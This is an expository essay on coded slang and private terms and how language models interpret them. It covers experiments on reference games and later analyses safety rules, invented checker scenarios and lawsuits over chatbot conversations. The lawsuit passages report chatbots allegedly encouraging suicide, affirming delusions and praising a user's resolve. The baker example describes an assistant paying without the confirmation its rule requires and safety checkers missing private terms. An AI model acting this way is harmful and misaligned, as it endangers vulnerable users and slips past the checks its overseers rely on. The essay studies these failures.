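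Children's slang is another source of very new vocabulary. Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, collected 100 expressions used by Generation Alpha, people born from 2010 onwards. Mehta was herself at a middle school in California. They tested 24 children aged 11 to 14, 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four language models. The percentages show how often each group correctly explained an expression, recognised how its meaning varied between platforms, and identified its possible risks:

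| | Children | Parents | Moderators | Claude | GPT-4 | Gemini | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 98.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% | 68.1% | 64.2% | 62.4% | 58.3% |
| Context | 96.0% | 42.0% | 45.0% | 56.2% | 52.3% | 48.7% | 42.1% |
| Risks | 92.0% | 35.0% | 38.0% | 42.3% | 38.4% | 36.2% | 32.5% |

The children's lead is so large partly because Mehta and Giunchiglia judged the models' answers against meanings that children had confirmed. That is a sensible way to mark a test of children's slang, but a disagreement between a child and a model then counts against the model.

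The comparison with moderators is more useful, because a platform that didn't use a model would rely on them. The models were slightly worse than the moderators at explaining expressions, about as good at identifying risks, and usually better at recognising how meanings varied. Both did badly on acronyms whose meanings had changed. The moderators identified the current use 28% of the time and the models 32%. The models are old, so their scores don't show how well a current one would do.

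Mehta and Giunchiglia also gave the models expressions without context and asked them to list each one's possible harmful meanings. "Let him cook", for example, can sincerely encourage a player who is doing well or mock one who is about to lose. A moderator has to decide which meaning applies in a particular conversation, and a model could be good at listing meanings but poor at choosing between them, or the reverse.

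### Not knowing the term

Models in these studies can make three kinds of errors: they fail to recognize a term, they recognize it but misjudge a particular use, or they flag speech that is innocent or between members of a group. Better models have reduced the first kind the most.

Part of the improvement comes from training on more text, including news articles and dictionary entries that explain codes. Better models can also make more use of context, as GPT-4 did when Fillies and Paschke added an example sentence. Tests from different years used different terms, so their scores don't give a rate of progress, but models clearly recognise more codes than GPT-3 did.

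Platforms can also handle terms that appeared after a model's training ended, because a moderator who learns what a term means can add a sentence about it to the model's instructions and use the updated instructions the same day. This shortens the delay between discovering a code and acting on it, but not the time it takes to discover the code.

Language models will still fail to interpret coded terms that have no public explanation and appear with few contextual clues. A term agreed on within one conversation has no dictionary entry, and a model that sees only the latest message may have nothing from which to infer its meaning. A more capable model can't recover information that is in neither its training data nor its context.

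### Misjudging a particular use

A model that knows "accountant" can mean a sex worker must still work out whether a given post uses the word that way. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) used language models to separate coded uses of dog whistles from ordinary uses of the same terms, producing a collection of 16,550 coded examples. This shows that models can find many clear cases. However, the collection includes only examples in which the researchers had high confidence, so it is weaker evidence about ambiguous posts, which moderators are most likely to get wrong.

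Better models should make fewer of these mistakes when they have the right information, but platforms often don't provide it. The comment "let him cook" doesn't show by itself whether the player was winning, nor does a raised-hand emoji show that the video above it contains Musk's gesture. Adding the earlier messages, the video and the relationship between the people involved may help more than switching to a stronger model. This extra context also costs more to process and gives the platform a reason to examine more of its users' private conversations.

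Results from a system in use are less encouraging than the laboratory results. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) examines chats on the online game platform Roblox, which usually masks common swearwords, though users often got around this with coded language. The researchers conclude from the pattern of masking that Roblox also uses AI to interpret context, yet most of the harmful exchanges they reviewed got through. In one case, Roblox masked part of a message, but a reader could still work out the racial insult from the rest of the conversation.

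The Roblox study shows that a platform can have context-aware software and still miss most of what a careful reader would notice. It doesn't show that the best models would fail the same way, because a company that must check a huge number of chat messages almost instantly may use a much smaller model than the ones in research papers.

### Flagging innocent and in-group speech

Better models can eliminate some false positives. A model that can interpret a sentence about soup and crackers should not treat "cracker" as a slur. *Policy Over Purpose* cites a large body of research showing that hate speech classifiers rely too much on the presence of certain words, including names for identities, features of African American English and reclaimed slurs, which some members of the targeted group use among themselves to express solidarity. A model that better accounts for how people use these words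 should produce fewer false positives.

But a model that learns more codes can also make new errors. A model that doesn't know the coded meaning of "accountant" can't mistake a real accountant's post for a coded one. Once it learns the code, it has to distinguish between the two meanings every time, and most people who use the word really do work in accounting. Sonnet 4.6 found more coded posts with the 11 classes, but it also flagged 50% more uncoded posts. A platform that measures only how many codes its model catches would count this as an improvement.

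The mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. Mehta and Giunchiglia report a 23% higher false-positive rate for expressions common among young people from minority communities. If the rate for other expressions were 10%, the rate for these would be 12.3% under a relative increase, or 33% under an increase in percentage points.

There may be no agreed answer for a model to learn about whether a post containing a reclaimed slur is hate speech. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people from LGBTQ, Black and women's communities whether they would report posts as hate speech. The study used three slurs that some members of these communities have reclaimed, and each person judged 100 posts containing a slur that had targeted their own community.

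The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when people agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.06 for the one against Black people. A platform that hired members of each community to decide the correct answers would therefore get very different answers depending on whom it hired.

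The sample was small, and the researchers recruited people through networks for AI researchers, so the exact values may not apply to these communities as a whole. Some of the disagreement also arose because the posts didn't show who had written them or who the writer's friends were. Annotators sometimes changed their answer depending on whether they imagined the author as a member of the group. Agreement was only slightly higher when they assumed the author was a member, so knowing this alone wouldn't have settled most disputes.

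Google's Perspective matched the annotators poorly. For two of the three slurs, its scores were closer to the annotators' judgements when they imagined that an outsider had written the post. A stronger model could do better by taking into account the target and whether the post was meant to degrade someone, the features most closely associated with people's decisions to report a post. But when two members of a community disagree about whether a post is hateful, the model's decision will contradict one of them. The platform can set a policy on which kind of mistake it prefers, and a more capable model will then make that kind of mistake more consistently.

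## How a person and an assistant come to share private terms

Two people who have to mention the same odd object several times usually settle on a short name for it within minutes, even if they have nothing to hide. That name is a local term, an expression whose meaning is known only to the people who settled on it within one conversation or relationship. A coded term on TikTok can't spread unless strangers can learn it, but a local term only has to work for the people who made it. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how such terms form, and computer scientists now run the same experiments on language models.

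### From a description to a name

The best-known version of the experiment is in *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986). Two students sat on either side of a screen, each with the same 12 cards. Each card showed a tangram, a silhouette made from seven simple pieces. One student, the director, had the cards in a particular order and described them so that the other, the matcher, could arrange hers to match. They could talk as much as they liked. The pair did the task six times in about 25 minutes, and the researchers shuffled the cards between rounds.

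One director described the same figure like this:

| Round | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" |
| 2 | "the person ice skating that has two arms?" |
| 3 | "the person ice skating, with two arms" |
| 4 to 6 | "the ice skater" |

Across eight pairs, directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. The number of times they spoke about each figure fell from 3.7 to about one. The pairs misplaced only 2% of the cards, so they weren't saving words by being careless.

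Descriptions also got shorter within the first round, by about 4.6 words from one card to the next, partly because fewer cards remained to confuse with the right one. By the sixth round, this drop was only 0.4 words. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that the drop would have stayed the same if directors had been responding only to the number of cards left. Once a pair had agreed on "the ice skater", they could use the name wherever the card came in the order.

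Matchers helped make the names. When another director described someone climbing stairs, the matcher asked whether the figure had a slanted diamond on its right side. That first discussion took 54 words, but by the sixth round "stair climber" was enough. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs describe each reference as an offer that the listener has to accept, for example by saying "okay" or moving on. A simple offer and acceptance was enough for 18% of placements in the first round and 84% in the last. Earlier research found that speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could reply.

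Eight pairs is a small sample, but later researchers repeated the game online with 83. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes the general pattern from that larger experiment, in which partners come to agree on what their terms mean while different pairs' terms become less alike. A second pair might call the ice skater "the waiter", and each pair would find the other's name puzzling.

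### Agreements that belong to a pair

In 1996 the psychologists Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark introduced the idea of a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement about how to think of an object and what to call it. Suppose two people are sorting pictures of several shoes and agree to call one "the loafer". If the other shoes are then removed, "the shoe" would be clear enough, but the two will tend to keep saying "the loafer". The agreement is specific to those two people, so either of them is more likely to go back to "the shoe" with a new partner.

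*When conceptual pacts are broken*, a study of listeners, compares Brennan and Clark's explanation, the pact, with a simpler one, that people repeat whatever name they last heard for a thing, no matter who said it. It reports that the effects on comprehension depended on the partner, which favours the pact.

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, measured what happens when an outsider takes over. A director completed six rounds of the tangram game with one matcher and then started again with a second. The researchers varied how much the second matcher had seen and heard of the first six rounds, with eight groups of students in each condition:

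| Where the second matcher had been | Director's words per figure, last round with first matcher | Director's words per figure, first round with second matcher | Seconds for that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the director | 8.8 | 15.4 | 70 |
| In another room, with video of the figures and sound | 11.3 | 22.6 | 128 |
| In the same room, hearing but not seeing the figures | 9.8 | 45.5 | 217 |
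| Elsewhere, hearing nothing | 8.2 | 30.4 | 196 |

Hearing the whole conversation did not help bystanders who couldn't see the figures, because a person can hear "stair climber" six times and still not know which shape it means. Directors used more words with these bystanders than with people who had heard nothing, although the difference in time was too small to be reliable.

The people watching by video had the same information as those at the table, and the directors knew it. Their first round still took nearly twice as long. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark think speakers are less confident about what someone outside a conversation has taken in. The video group came from a different university, but that probably doesn't explain the gap, because all the groups had been about equally fast with their first matchers.

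These figures measure how hard a pair had to work when the newcomer could ask questions, which someone reading a transcript can't do. In experiments from 1989, Schober and Clark found that overhearers understood less than the partners did, and that those who listened from the beginning did better than those who joined after the pair had settled on its names. A moderator who reads only the end of a long conversation is in the same position as the overhearers who joined late.

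### Learning what a partner means

*Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) gives the example of a patient who asks a nurse for the back pain medicine in a small blue bottle, and a week later just asks for his "back meds". The nurse has to work out what the phrase means to this patient.

*From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) models how people come to share terms as a problem of uncertainty. In the model, each person starts with a rough idea of what a partner might mean by a word and revises it with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a meaning after new evidence.

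Suppose the patient has both tablets and an ointment for his back. When he first says "back meds", the nurse thinks there is a 30% chance that he means the tablets and a 70% chance that he means the ointment. He then asks for a glass of water. She thinks he would do that 60% of the time if he wanted the tablets, but only 10% of the time if he wanted the ointment. The probability that he means the tablets is now

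(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72.

A second clue of the same strength would raise it to about 0.94.

At first, a short phrase for the blue bottle might be misunderstood, so it is worth using extra words to describe it. After a few successful exchanges, the short phrase is nearly as safe and takes much less effort, which helps explain why descriptions shrink.

The nurse shouldn't be 94% sure what the next patient means by "back meds", because what she has learned is mostly about one man. Hawkins and colleagues therefore add a second level to the model, which represents her beliefs about people in general. These beliefs change slightly after one patient and a lot after ten who all use the phrase the same way. A local term can become a community's coded term by the same process, as more people turn out to use it in the same sense.

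Other researchers think people mostly repeat words automatically after hearing them. That may account for some of the repetition, but it doesn't easily explain why the directors' descriptions in the 1992 experiment, which had become short by the sixth round, grew longer again when the partner changed.

A language model has a rough equivalent of both levels. Training gives it expectations about what people in general mean by a word, and the current conversation gives it evidence about this user. The conversation normally doesn't change the model's parameters, so anything it learns about "back meds" has to come from text still available to it.

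### Understanding a term and using it

An assistant can fully understand a user's term without ever using it, and in early tests models were much better at understanding such terms than at using them. Hua and Artzi tested five models on a version of the reference game with four similar photographs, each of which came up six times. The models could see the whole history of the game.

As listeners, the models had to identify photographs from messages that people had written in earlier games. The messages became shorter as those games went on. GPT-4 became more accurate with repetition, much as people do, while the other models improved less or only in easier versions of the task. Because the messages were recorded, the speaker couldn't explain further when a model was confused, as they could have for a human matcher.

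As speakers, none of the five models became more efficient without being told to. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer messages as the game went on, and the two open models mostly repeated themselves. When Hua and Artzi asked for shorter messages, the three stronger models complied but kept changing their words, so the listener had to interpret a new description each time. They behaved more like people only after the researchers also told them to reuse words from their earlier messages and stick with the final version.

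Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, showed that a model can learn from examples to shorten repeated references. They searched 2,000 television scripts for things that characters mentioned at length and later mentioned more briefly. They trained two small models to prefer the full form for a first mention, when the listener has no history to rely on, and the short form for a later mention.

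In a text-only game that the models hadn't trained on, players had to describe household objects without naming them. Over six repetitions, one trained model, based on Google's Gemma, shortened its messages from 42.1 characters to 31.0 (26%). The other, based on Meta's Llama, shortened them by 14%. People got down to 17.3 characters. None of the untrained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, became more efficient.

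The human players in that comparison didn't know they were describing objects to GPT-4o. This suggests that a person will develop short names with a machine that responds suitably. But Hua and colleagues excluded 35.5% of the games because the speakers kept introducing new words, apparently thinking that the rules required it. Removing the inconsistent players was bound to make the rest look consistent. A smaller trial with human listeners had a similar share of such players, 30.6%, so the machine probably didn't cause the inconsistency. The experiment doesn't show how people behave when they know they are talking to an assistant.

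Vaduguru and colleagues taught a model to shorten its descriptions without giving it any examples of people doing so. The model produced four descriptions of a picture, and a second model guessed which picture each one described. Training then favoured the shortest description that led to a correct guess.

Suppose the four descriptions have 12, 7, 4 and 2 words, and only the two-word one fails. The model learns to prefer the four-word description to the other three. Later in the game, the listener has seen more of the history and may understand a two-word description, in which case the model learns to prefer that one. The model thus learns to shorten its messages as the history grows, although no single comparison rewards it for using fewer words than last time.

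This model's messages to human listeners became 41% shorter over a game with photographs and 29% shorter over one with tangrams, while the listeners' success increased. When the researchers rewarded success alone, messages became 7% longer. That may help explain why ordinary assistants are so wordy. Vaduguru and colleagues cite evidence that training on people's ratings makes models' answers longer, and assistants aren't obviously penalized for unnecessary sentences.

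### Two copies of GPT-5

In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested whether a newer model would form pacts on its own. They had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents play a tangram game and compared them with 42 human pairs from an existing collection. The players took turns as director, so each agent both gave and received descriptions.

People identified the right shape in 99.8% of rounds in the game, and the agents in 95%. But by the last part of a session, people used about 30% as many content words per round as at the start, while the agents still used about 90%. A typical agent message had 59 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about seven for a person. Where people might say "the batman", GPT-5 described a lime-green crown with three prongs on a wide, low rectangle.

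The agents' descriptions also had many words in common, which could look like agreement. To check whether it was, Wang and colleagues matched rounds from different pairs who were describing the same shape at about the same stage of the game. If a pair's shared words came from its own history, these mismatched partners should share far fewer words.

When people talked to each other, the odds that a turn contained an expression both partners used were nearly seven times higher in real pairs than in mismatched ones. With GPT-5 agents, about 98% of turns contained such an expression in both real and mismatched pairs, because the agents would have used the same words with any partner.

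This is good evidence that GPT-5 didn't need pacts to play the game, but weaker evidence that it can't form them. Two copies of one model start with almost the same vocabulary, so they have little to negotiate. A user who calls a shape "Gerald" would give the model more reason to adapt. The agents also had less practice, because a session ended whenever a director revealed the target shape's label. They referred to each shape 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people. Wang and colleagues point out, however, that people were already using shorter descriptions by the second mention.

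They didn't pair GPT-5 with people, although they cite a 2026 study by Zeng and others in which models failed to establish common ground in a similar game. GPT-5 is now more than a year old. *Gesturing Toward Abstraction* (2026), a study of how people collaborate on physical tasks, also says that current models rarely form conventions with users, but it bases this claim on the earlier work by Hua and others.

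Assistants can still adopt their users' words. Wang and colleagues describe research from 2025 in which dialogues written by language models showed exaggerated alignment, with the speakers' wording growing more and more similar, whereas in human conversation the similarity levels off. Repeating a word that the user has just typed is easy, but models have rarely replaced their own long description with a short name and kept to it on their own.

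A wordy assistant can make a private term easier for outsiders to understand. If a user asks for "the Friday thing" and the assistant replies that it will prepare the weekly sales summary, the transcript contains a definition. An assistant trained to be brief might just answer "Done". Training that makes conversation more efficient for the user can make it harder for anyone else to follow.

### From the game to real conversations

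In a reference game, both players know that the target is one of a fixed set of pictures. They usually learn straight away whether the listener chose correctly. A user who mentions "the Friday thing" gives the assistant no list of possible meanings, and may not notice a wrong guess for days.

The assistant may also fail to ask for clarification. In the tangram game, matchers asked for more description in 36% of placements in the first round. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shaikh and others which found that language models tend to presume common ground instead of building it. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs note that when a listener carries on without asking, she signals that she has understood, even if she hasn't. An assistant that answers fluently gives the same signal, so a user may believe the two of them have agreed on a term when the assistant has only guessed its meaning.

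Hua and colleagues' second test was closer to ordinary use. They took 481 points in written conversations where a human agent, answering questions from a document about a subject such as social security, had referred to something again in fewer words. They asked models to write the same reply and had GPT-4o judge whose wording was more concise. The human agent's wording was more concise than GPT-4o's own in 192 cases and less concise in 73, and most of the others were ties. The comparison favored the human agent because the researchers had chosen only places where the human had shortened something.

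Even this test covers only single replies, and the games last only a few dozen turns. The newest experiments can be even narrower. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) tests a program that receives human descriptions but can't reply, and describes this as measuring "only a fragment" of how partners adapt to each other. Wang and colleagues also warn against applying results from such games to open-ended conversation.

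None of these experiments followed people and their assistants through weeks of real work, so they can't show how often local terms arise there or how long they last. Field evidence on both questions is thin. It is reasonable to expect such terms to be common, because people readily invent them and models can often understand them, but that is an inference from laboratory results.

Real local terms may name procedures as well as objects. *Gesturing Toward Abstraction* notes that collaborators combine complicated steps into a single instruction. "The Friday thing" could mean collecting figures from three spreadsheets, leaving out one region and emailing the result to a manager. If the assistant misremembers one step, the name will still sound right to both the person and the assistant.

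### How a term survives the conversation

People carry their pacts in memory. An assistant needs the application around it to keep the relevant text and supply it again.

The first place for that text is the context window, the amount of text a model can process at one time. The model can use the user's explanation of "the Friday thing" as long as it is still in the window. Hua and Artzi kept the entire game in the window for this reason. When a conversation grows too long, the application has to drop or summarise part of it, often starting with the oldest messages. The explanation of a term may then disappear while the term still appears in newer messages. This puts the assistant in the same position as Schober and Clark's late overhearers, even though it was there from the start.

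A new session normally begins without the earlier conversation. The director in the 1992 experiment could see that a new matcher had sat down, and adjusted. But a user who opens a new chat sees the same name and screen, so they may keep using terms that the assistant can no longer interpret.

Some applications deal with this by saving memories, short notes about the user that the software can insert into later conversations. A note might record that "the Friday thing" means the weekly sales summary. That would be enough to make the term usable again, but it leaves out the discussion that produced it, including any exceptions the user mentioned. A worse note might include only the user's wish to have the Friday thing done before noon, without defining the term.

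Standing instructions are text that the user writes once and the application supplies at the start of each conversation. They are the most dependable way to keep a local term, because the user can define it in full and check the wording. They also make the term more like an entry in a private dictionary, since anyone who can read the instructions can learn it.

Saved text can also outlast the agreement it records. Two people can revise a conceptual pact in passing, but a note stays the same until the user or the software changes it. If the user decides in March that the Friday summary should go to a different manager, and nobody updates the note, the assistant may still send the summary to the old manager in a new session in April.

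## Shared terms and the safety rules of assistants, 2024 to 2026

People also make up names for things that a safety rule covers, and misunderstanding one of these can do more harm than sending a sales summary to the wrong manager. Developers write the rules in general language before the conversation starts, so they can't include a name that a user and an assistant agree on later. The assistant, or a program that checks its work, has to recognise that the rule covers what the name refers to.

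### The usual parcel

In an invented example, a baker uses an assistant that can make transfers from her business account. The company that supplies the assistant has given it one rule about money, which is to ask the user before any payment. At turn 12 of a long conversation (each message from either side is a turn), the baker writes that she is tired of typing "monthly payment to the flour mill" and will call it a parcel. By turn 60, she and the assistant also use "parcel" for payments to her dairy and her packaging supplier. At turn 200, she writes, "Send the usual parcel."

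The rule applies, because the transfer is a payment whatever the baker calls it. Suppose the company also runs a separate program that checks the conversation after every turn. Whether the checker can tell that the rule applies depends on how much it reads:

| Reader | Text available at turn 200 | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Checker that reads one message | "Send the usual parcel" | A delivery |
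| Checker that reads the last 20 turns | Recent uses of "parcel", if there are any | A delivery, unless a recent turn mentions money |
| Checker that reads everything | The definition at turn 12 and every later use | A payment, if it connects turn 12 with turn 200 |
| The assistant | Whatever is still in its context window, any saved notes, and the details of the transfer | A payment |

A better language model wouldn't help the first checker, because the message doesn't contain the information. The second checker could work out the meaning if the baker happened to mention at turn 190 that the mill was still waiting for its £480 parcel, but not if she spent those turns on a recipe.

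The third checker has everything it needs, but it has to read far more. If each turn has 100 words, a checker that reads only the newest message gets through 20,000 words in the whole conversation. One that reads the last 20 turns each time gets through 381,000. One that starts again from the beginning after every turn reads

100 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 100 × (200 × 201) / 2 = 2,010,000 words,

or about a hundred times as many as the first. Software can reuse some of its earlier processing, so the cost needn't rise by that much, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would still notice it.

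Unlike the three checkers, the assistant has to work out what "parcel" means before it can give the bank a payee and an amount. If it took the word literally, it would try to book a courier. So if it pays the mill without asking, it has interpreted the word correctly and made a mistake afterwards. It may have failed to connect "parcel" with "payment" in the rule, or it may have treated the baker's request as the permission the rule requires.

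When an assistant only talks, a missed meaning is much harder to notice. A reply to "I'm going home" can sound sensible even if the assistant hasn't worked out what "home" means to the user.

### Ordinary words in court filings

Several lawsuits describe conversations with chatbots in which ordinary words had come to refer to death. These cases are evidence of the danger of private terms only if the chatbot failed to recognise that meaning, since a chatbot that recognised it and still responded badly had a problem other than vocabulary.

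Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February. An order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, reproduces Setzer's last exchange with a character from *Game of Thrones*. He promised to come home to the character, which asked him to do so as soon as possible. When he asked what would happen if he came home right then, the character urged him to. He died shortly afterwards. The judge had to treat Garcia's allegations as true at that stage of the case, so the order isn't a finding that events happened this way.

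In an earlier exchange, the boy had called his present world cruel and promised to keep living and trying to get back to the character. Anyone who reads both exchanges knowing how he died will probably take "home" to mean somewhere he could reach only by dying. That meaning was less obvious before his death. He had promised to stay alive, and in the romance he and the character were acting out, a lover might well come home from a journey, so the software may simply have continued the story.

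Other allegations make this a weaker example of a missed meaning. The family's lawyers write in Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* that he had expressed suicidal thoughts to a character, and that the system kept returning to the subject instead of activating effective safeguards. If so, a system that understood "come home" might have replied just as badly.

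The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred the claims and that the app wasn't a product under liability law. Google also argued that it hadn't made or distributed the app. The judge allowed much of the case to proceed in May 2025, but these legal disputes didn't concern what the software had recognised. A Character.AI spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company moderated its characters partly with blocklists that it regularly expanded, but such a list could hardly include a phrase as ordinary as "come home".

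According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case in January 2026 after the parties agreed to settle, and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants also settled four other cases, on terms that weren't immediately available. The agreement did not establish whether the software had failed to detect the meaning.

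Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in the autumn of 2025, and his mother, Stephanie Gray, sued OpenAI in January 2026. He had first used ChatGPT mainly for silly stories and for inside jokes with his partner, according to 404 Media's *Tell Everyone*. Later, he and ChatGPT had names for each other, Juniper and Seeker, which Courthouse News' *Mother says ChatGPT used son’s favorite book to encourage his suicide* reports as part of Gray's account of her son's emotional dependence. The names were private terms, but they didn't hide anything from a safety rule.

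Gray's more serious allegation is that in October 2025 ChatGPT reinterpreted *Goodnight Moon*, her son's favourite childhood book, as a book about accepting death, and later praised him for having the strength to go through with suicide. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* adds that, according to the suit, he had already discussed his mental health with ChatGPT in detail.

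An outsider who saw only the book's title in a later message would have missed its new meaning. But if Gray's account is accurate, ChatGPT understood that meaning because it had supplied much of it. The case would then be about a harmful response to a subject that was already clear, and would give little support to the precedent.

OpenAI told CBS News that the death was a "very tragic situation", that it was reviewing the filings, and that it had continued to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress. On 3 February 2026 a judge grouped Gray's suit with 11 others in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned. Later that month, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asked people to reserve judgement because first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. The request is self-interested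 but reasonable, since lawyers choose which messages to quote in a complaint.

Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) describes what may be the best example of an assistant missing a user's meaning. Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, survived a suicide attempt in March 2025. His lawyers allege that he had come to believe he was Jesus, and that ChatGPT encouraged the belief and wrote to him as God. He told it that he wanted to come home, and later that he was going offline. Days after the suicide attempt, he wrote from hospital that his attempt to go offline had failed. ChatGPT replied that he was still very much online, and asked whether he wanted a systems check or to "go dark for real this time".

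His lawyers say this reply was an attempt to draw him back towards suicide. The offer of a systems check suggests instead that the software treated "offline" as a joke about computers and continued it. If so, it missed what he meant by the word at a critical moment.

But Lines's lawyers also describe messages that needed much less decoding. Before the attempt, he asked ChatGPT to take him out of this "timeline" and make people not miss him. ChatGPT allegedly endorsed his choice and told him that others would be largely unaffected. Five days after the reply about going dark, it allegedly told him that he had survived because it hadn't let him go. By then its replies clearly reflected that he had nearly died, although he may have explained this more plainly in the meantime.

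"Come home" isn't a very private term either. Christians have long spoken of God calling the dead home, so the phrase will have appeared many times in a language model's training data, and death is an obvious meaning to consider in a conversation about God. "Offline" is a much less common word for being dead, so the exchange from the hospital is better evidence of a missed meaning than the earlier exchanges.

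The suit over the death of Adam Raine, who was 16, is a useful contrast because the conversations were plainly about suicide. According to Fortune (2025), Raine mentioned suicide 213 times in his conversations with ChatGPT, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems also identified 377 messages as relating to self-harm. If these figures are right, the software repeatedly detected the meaning and the failure came afterward, so even a perfect dictionary of private terms wouldn't have prevented it.

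OpenAI's records could help show whether the model missed what Lines meant by going offline. If OpenAI's classifiers gave that message a low risk score and his plainer messages high ones, that would suggest the model missed it. If they gave high scores to both, his case would look more like Raine's. Neither result would be conclusive, because the classifiers are separate from the model that writes the replies. More such records may come out in court. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) discusses eight new suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs.

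Gordon and Lines both used GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, so their conversations are poor evidence of how a current model would reply.

### What OpenAI measured in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It explained that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

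The person in this example has already stated the intent plainly, so an unfamiliar word did not cause the failure. OpenAI also admitted that its systems had failed to block some content, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity. A private term could cause that kind of error, but so could sarcasm, understatement or a badly chosen threshold.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the company's latest models remained more than 95% reliable in long conversations. OpenAI had based these test conversations on real situations and chosen ones in which models were likely to fail. On a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version.

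The 95% and the 91% come from different tests, so they don't show that the model does better in long conversations than in short ones. They also don't measure how often the model errs in ordinary use, because OpenAI picked hard cases. Clinicians who judged the replies didn't fully agree on what a good reply is, and they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

Private terms could also distort safety scores. In an addendum to GPT-5's system card, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI explains that it used language models as graders to check whether replies contained anything its policies disallow. A grader that didn't recognise a private term could mark a harmful reply as safe, which would raise the model's score.

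OpenAI's estimates of suicide risk among ChatGPT users have a similar weakness. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That figure would exclude anyone who expressed this only through private terms. A second estimate, that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, includes implicit signs, but only those OpenAI's software could detect.

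In February 2026 OpenAI announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. Its results from that May, reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), are more relevant to private terms because they concern requests that look ordinary on their own but mean something different after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. With new training, safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

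OpenAI didn't give the rates before and after the change. A 50% improvement could mean an increase from 40% to 60%, which would leave a 40% failure rate, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave a 10% failure rate. If the company meant percentage points, the increase could have been from 40% to 90%.

Earlier messages can also change what a request means even when it contains no private term. A man might write that he wants to hurt his neighbour and, 50 messages later, ask what time people on his street usually leave for work. Every word in the question has its normal meaning, but his first message gives a reason not to answer. A model could learn to handle such cases well and still lose track of what a private term like "parcel" means.

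None of these OpenAI results separates the effect of a private term from the effect of a long conversation. A researcher could do this with four versions of the baker's conversation. In every version she defines "parcel" at turn 12, but she asks for the payment either at turn 20 or at turn 200, and either in plain words or with the private term. The table shows invented rates at which an assistant might pay without asking:

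| Request | At turn 20 | At turn 200 |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay the mill" | 2% | 10% |
| "Send the usual parcel" | 6% | 30% |

In this example, length adds 8 percentage points when the request is plain, and the private term adds 4 when the conversation is short. If the two effects were additive, the last figure would be 14%. The other 16 points come from the combination, perhaps because the assistant makes less use of the rule when both the rule and the definition are far back in the text. The researcher would need about 200 conversations of each kind to tell a 10% failure rate from a 20% one with reasonable confidence, and more to estimate the combined effect.

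The researcher should also copy each conversation and ask the assistant in the copy what "parcel" means. If it answers correctly there but pays without asking in the original, it understood the term. Without this step, the test would confuse the same two failures that are hard to tell apart in the lawsuits.

### Platforms and assistants compared

A private term is in one respect harder to detect than the codes on TikTok or Weibo, because it isn't used in public. Popular codes appear in thousands of posts, so moderators can search for them, users can report them and journalists can explain them. Nobody outside the conversation has seen the baker's use of "parcel".

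The company can't add "parcel" to its list of words that require confirmation either, because that would interrupt every customer who wanted to post a package. Unlike a platform, the company can only describe meanings, because the terms don't exist when it writes the rules.

In other respects the assistant's task is much easier, because the transcript often contains a definition, as it does at turn 12, whereas a moderator who reads "I'm an accountant" on TikTok usually has none. But the definition may have dropped out of the context window or never existed. In the messages that the court filings quote, neither Setzer nor Lines explained what he meant by "home".

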